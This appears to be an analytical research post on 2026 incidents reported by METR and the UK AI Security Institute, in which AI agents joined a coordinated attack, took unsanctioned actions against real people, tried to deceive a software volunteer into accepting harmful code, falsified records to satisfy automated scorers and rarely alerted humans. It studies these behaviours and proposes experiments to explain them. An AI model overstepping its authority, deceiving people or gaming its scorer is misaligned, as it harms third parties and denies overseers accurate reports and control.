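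Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. One agent recognized another's actions as malicious and refused to take part. Several others questioned whether the attack was ethical, but most of them carried on. One accepted that the attack was out of scope but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. None of the agents alerted a human, and METR's search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so.

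METR doesn't report how many of the remaining agents refused and how many were busy with something else. The agents that joined may have done so for different reasons. A defender of the convergence claim could dismiss a single refusal as noise, since predicting that every agent would join would have been right nine times in ten, but that prediction doesn't identify a goal the agents shared.

### The British tests

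On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered a smaller incident in its own research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security exercise by seven models. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organizations:

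| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5's runs weren't independent, so we can't infer that it generally oversteps in about a fifth of runs. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and used messages that an earlier one had left in public. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting harmful code for a public software project. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

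AISI concludes that the agents were trying to complete the exercise, and that deception was a by-product. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In others, the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise as intended and still overstepped, so an impossible task can't fully explain the behavior.

This leaves open whether the agents cared about solving the exercise or about the score they expected for solving it. AISI also can't be sure that the agents knew they were affecting real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which an agent decided that GitHub, the website where developers share code, was probably real, but the agent still seems to have treated the developers there as part of the test. If so, it may have been playing the role of an attacker, and might have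 acted differently if it had believed the people were real.

### Signs of long-term aims

Neither incident gives clear evidence of a plan beyond the agents' tasks. METR had looked for such evidence a few months earlier in its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It drew on published reports, incidents that companies had described to it privately, and cheating in its own tests.

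The July agents tried to gain access to more and more systems. Instrumental convergence predicts this for agents seeking long-term power, but also for agents with many other goals, including passing a test. Whom the agents tried to deceive is better evidence of what they were pursuing. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's transcripts were interested in falsifying records of their own actions, and in the cases METR saw, their aim was always to satisfy the automated scorer. They rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. An agent with plans beyond its current run should have worried about humans, who could shut it down or retrain it.

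This is evidence against the agents being schemers seeking long-run power, but it doesn't rule that out. The Frontier Risk Report also found that agents were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement than at engineering, so they may have been unable to pursue a long-term plan. A schemer waiting for a better opportunity might not have caused an incident at all.

### Reward-seeker, kludge or role

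If the agents were reward-seekers with one definite aim, that would explain why nearly all the recruits wanted to know about the scorer and why one cancelled an experiment that endangered its own task. It wouldn't explain why an agent gave its notes to a successor, unless the agent counted the successor's score as its own.

A kludge of separate habits would explain the mixture better. Training may have rewarded agents for working around obstacles, collecting access that might be useful later, and cooperating when asked. Such agents could join an attack without knowing how it would help. But one can invent a set of habits to fit almost any behaviour, so this explanation is useful only if it predicts what the agents would do in other circumstances.

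The agents may also have taken on a role suggested by their surroundings, much as language models state different preferences when they speak as different politicians. The message board looked like a workplace, with projects, assignments and rules about who could veto what. Some agents joined a project with little deliberation. When one asked the group for permission to email a real researcher, another vetoed it as improper, and the first obeyed. But many of the agents were already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board, so a role learned from the group can't explain how the cheating began.

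Experiments that change one circumstance at a time could separate these explanations:

| Change | Reward-seeker | Kludge | Role taken from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that the scorer checks only the answer | Submits the answer and stops | May go on collecting access out of habit | Continues while the group has work for it |
| The other agents on the board follow the rules | Keeps looking for a way to cheat | Cheats if the task triggers the habit | Follows the rules |
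| The agent has already passed and can help others | Stops, if only its own score matters to it | Helps if the request resembles those in training | Helps if its role requires it |

The agents would have to believe what the researchers told them, which is hard to ensure, since a late copy of o3 sometimes treated a plain warning as a bluff. Researchers would also have to repeat each test many times from the same starting point. The July records can't replace such tests, because the board changed constantly and no two agents found it in the same state. Outsiders can't test the research model now that OpenAI has deactivated it, but they could test GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent might also combine these motives, for example by adopting the group's role only while it expected this to raise its score.

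### What incidents leave out

METR counted motives only among agents that joined the attack. If agents that never joined were just as interested in the scorer, that interest can't explain why the others joined. Nearly all the transcripts also came from agents that had used the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that communicated were at most about 6% of the total. The rest may have solved their tasks, given up, cheated alone or never found the board.

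The circumstances were unusual too. Many of the July agents had impossible tasks and budgets to run for days, and both OpenAI and AISI had turned off filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings. Everyday tasks such as booking a flight rarely give an agent a reason to attack another company, so agents could overstep far less often in ordinary use than the incidents suggest.

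Incident reports could also miss misconduct that nobody notices. AISI's security team found its incident because of unusual data transfers, which would not have revealed an agent that quietly falsified a result. To learn what agents usually pursue, researchers would need a random sample of runs, including uneventful ones, and a record of how often each agent could have cheated but didn't.
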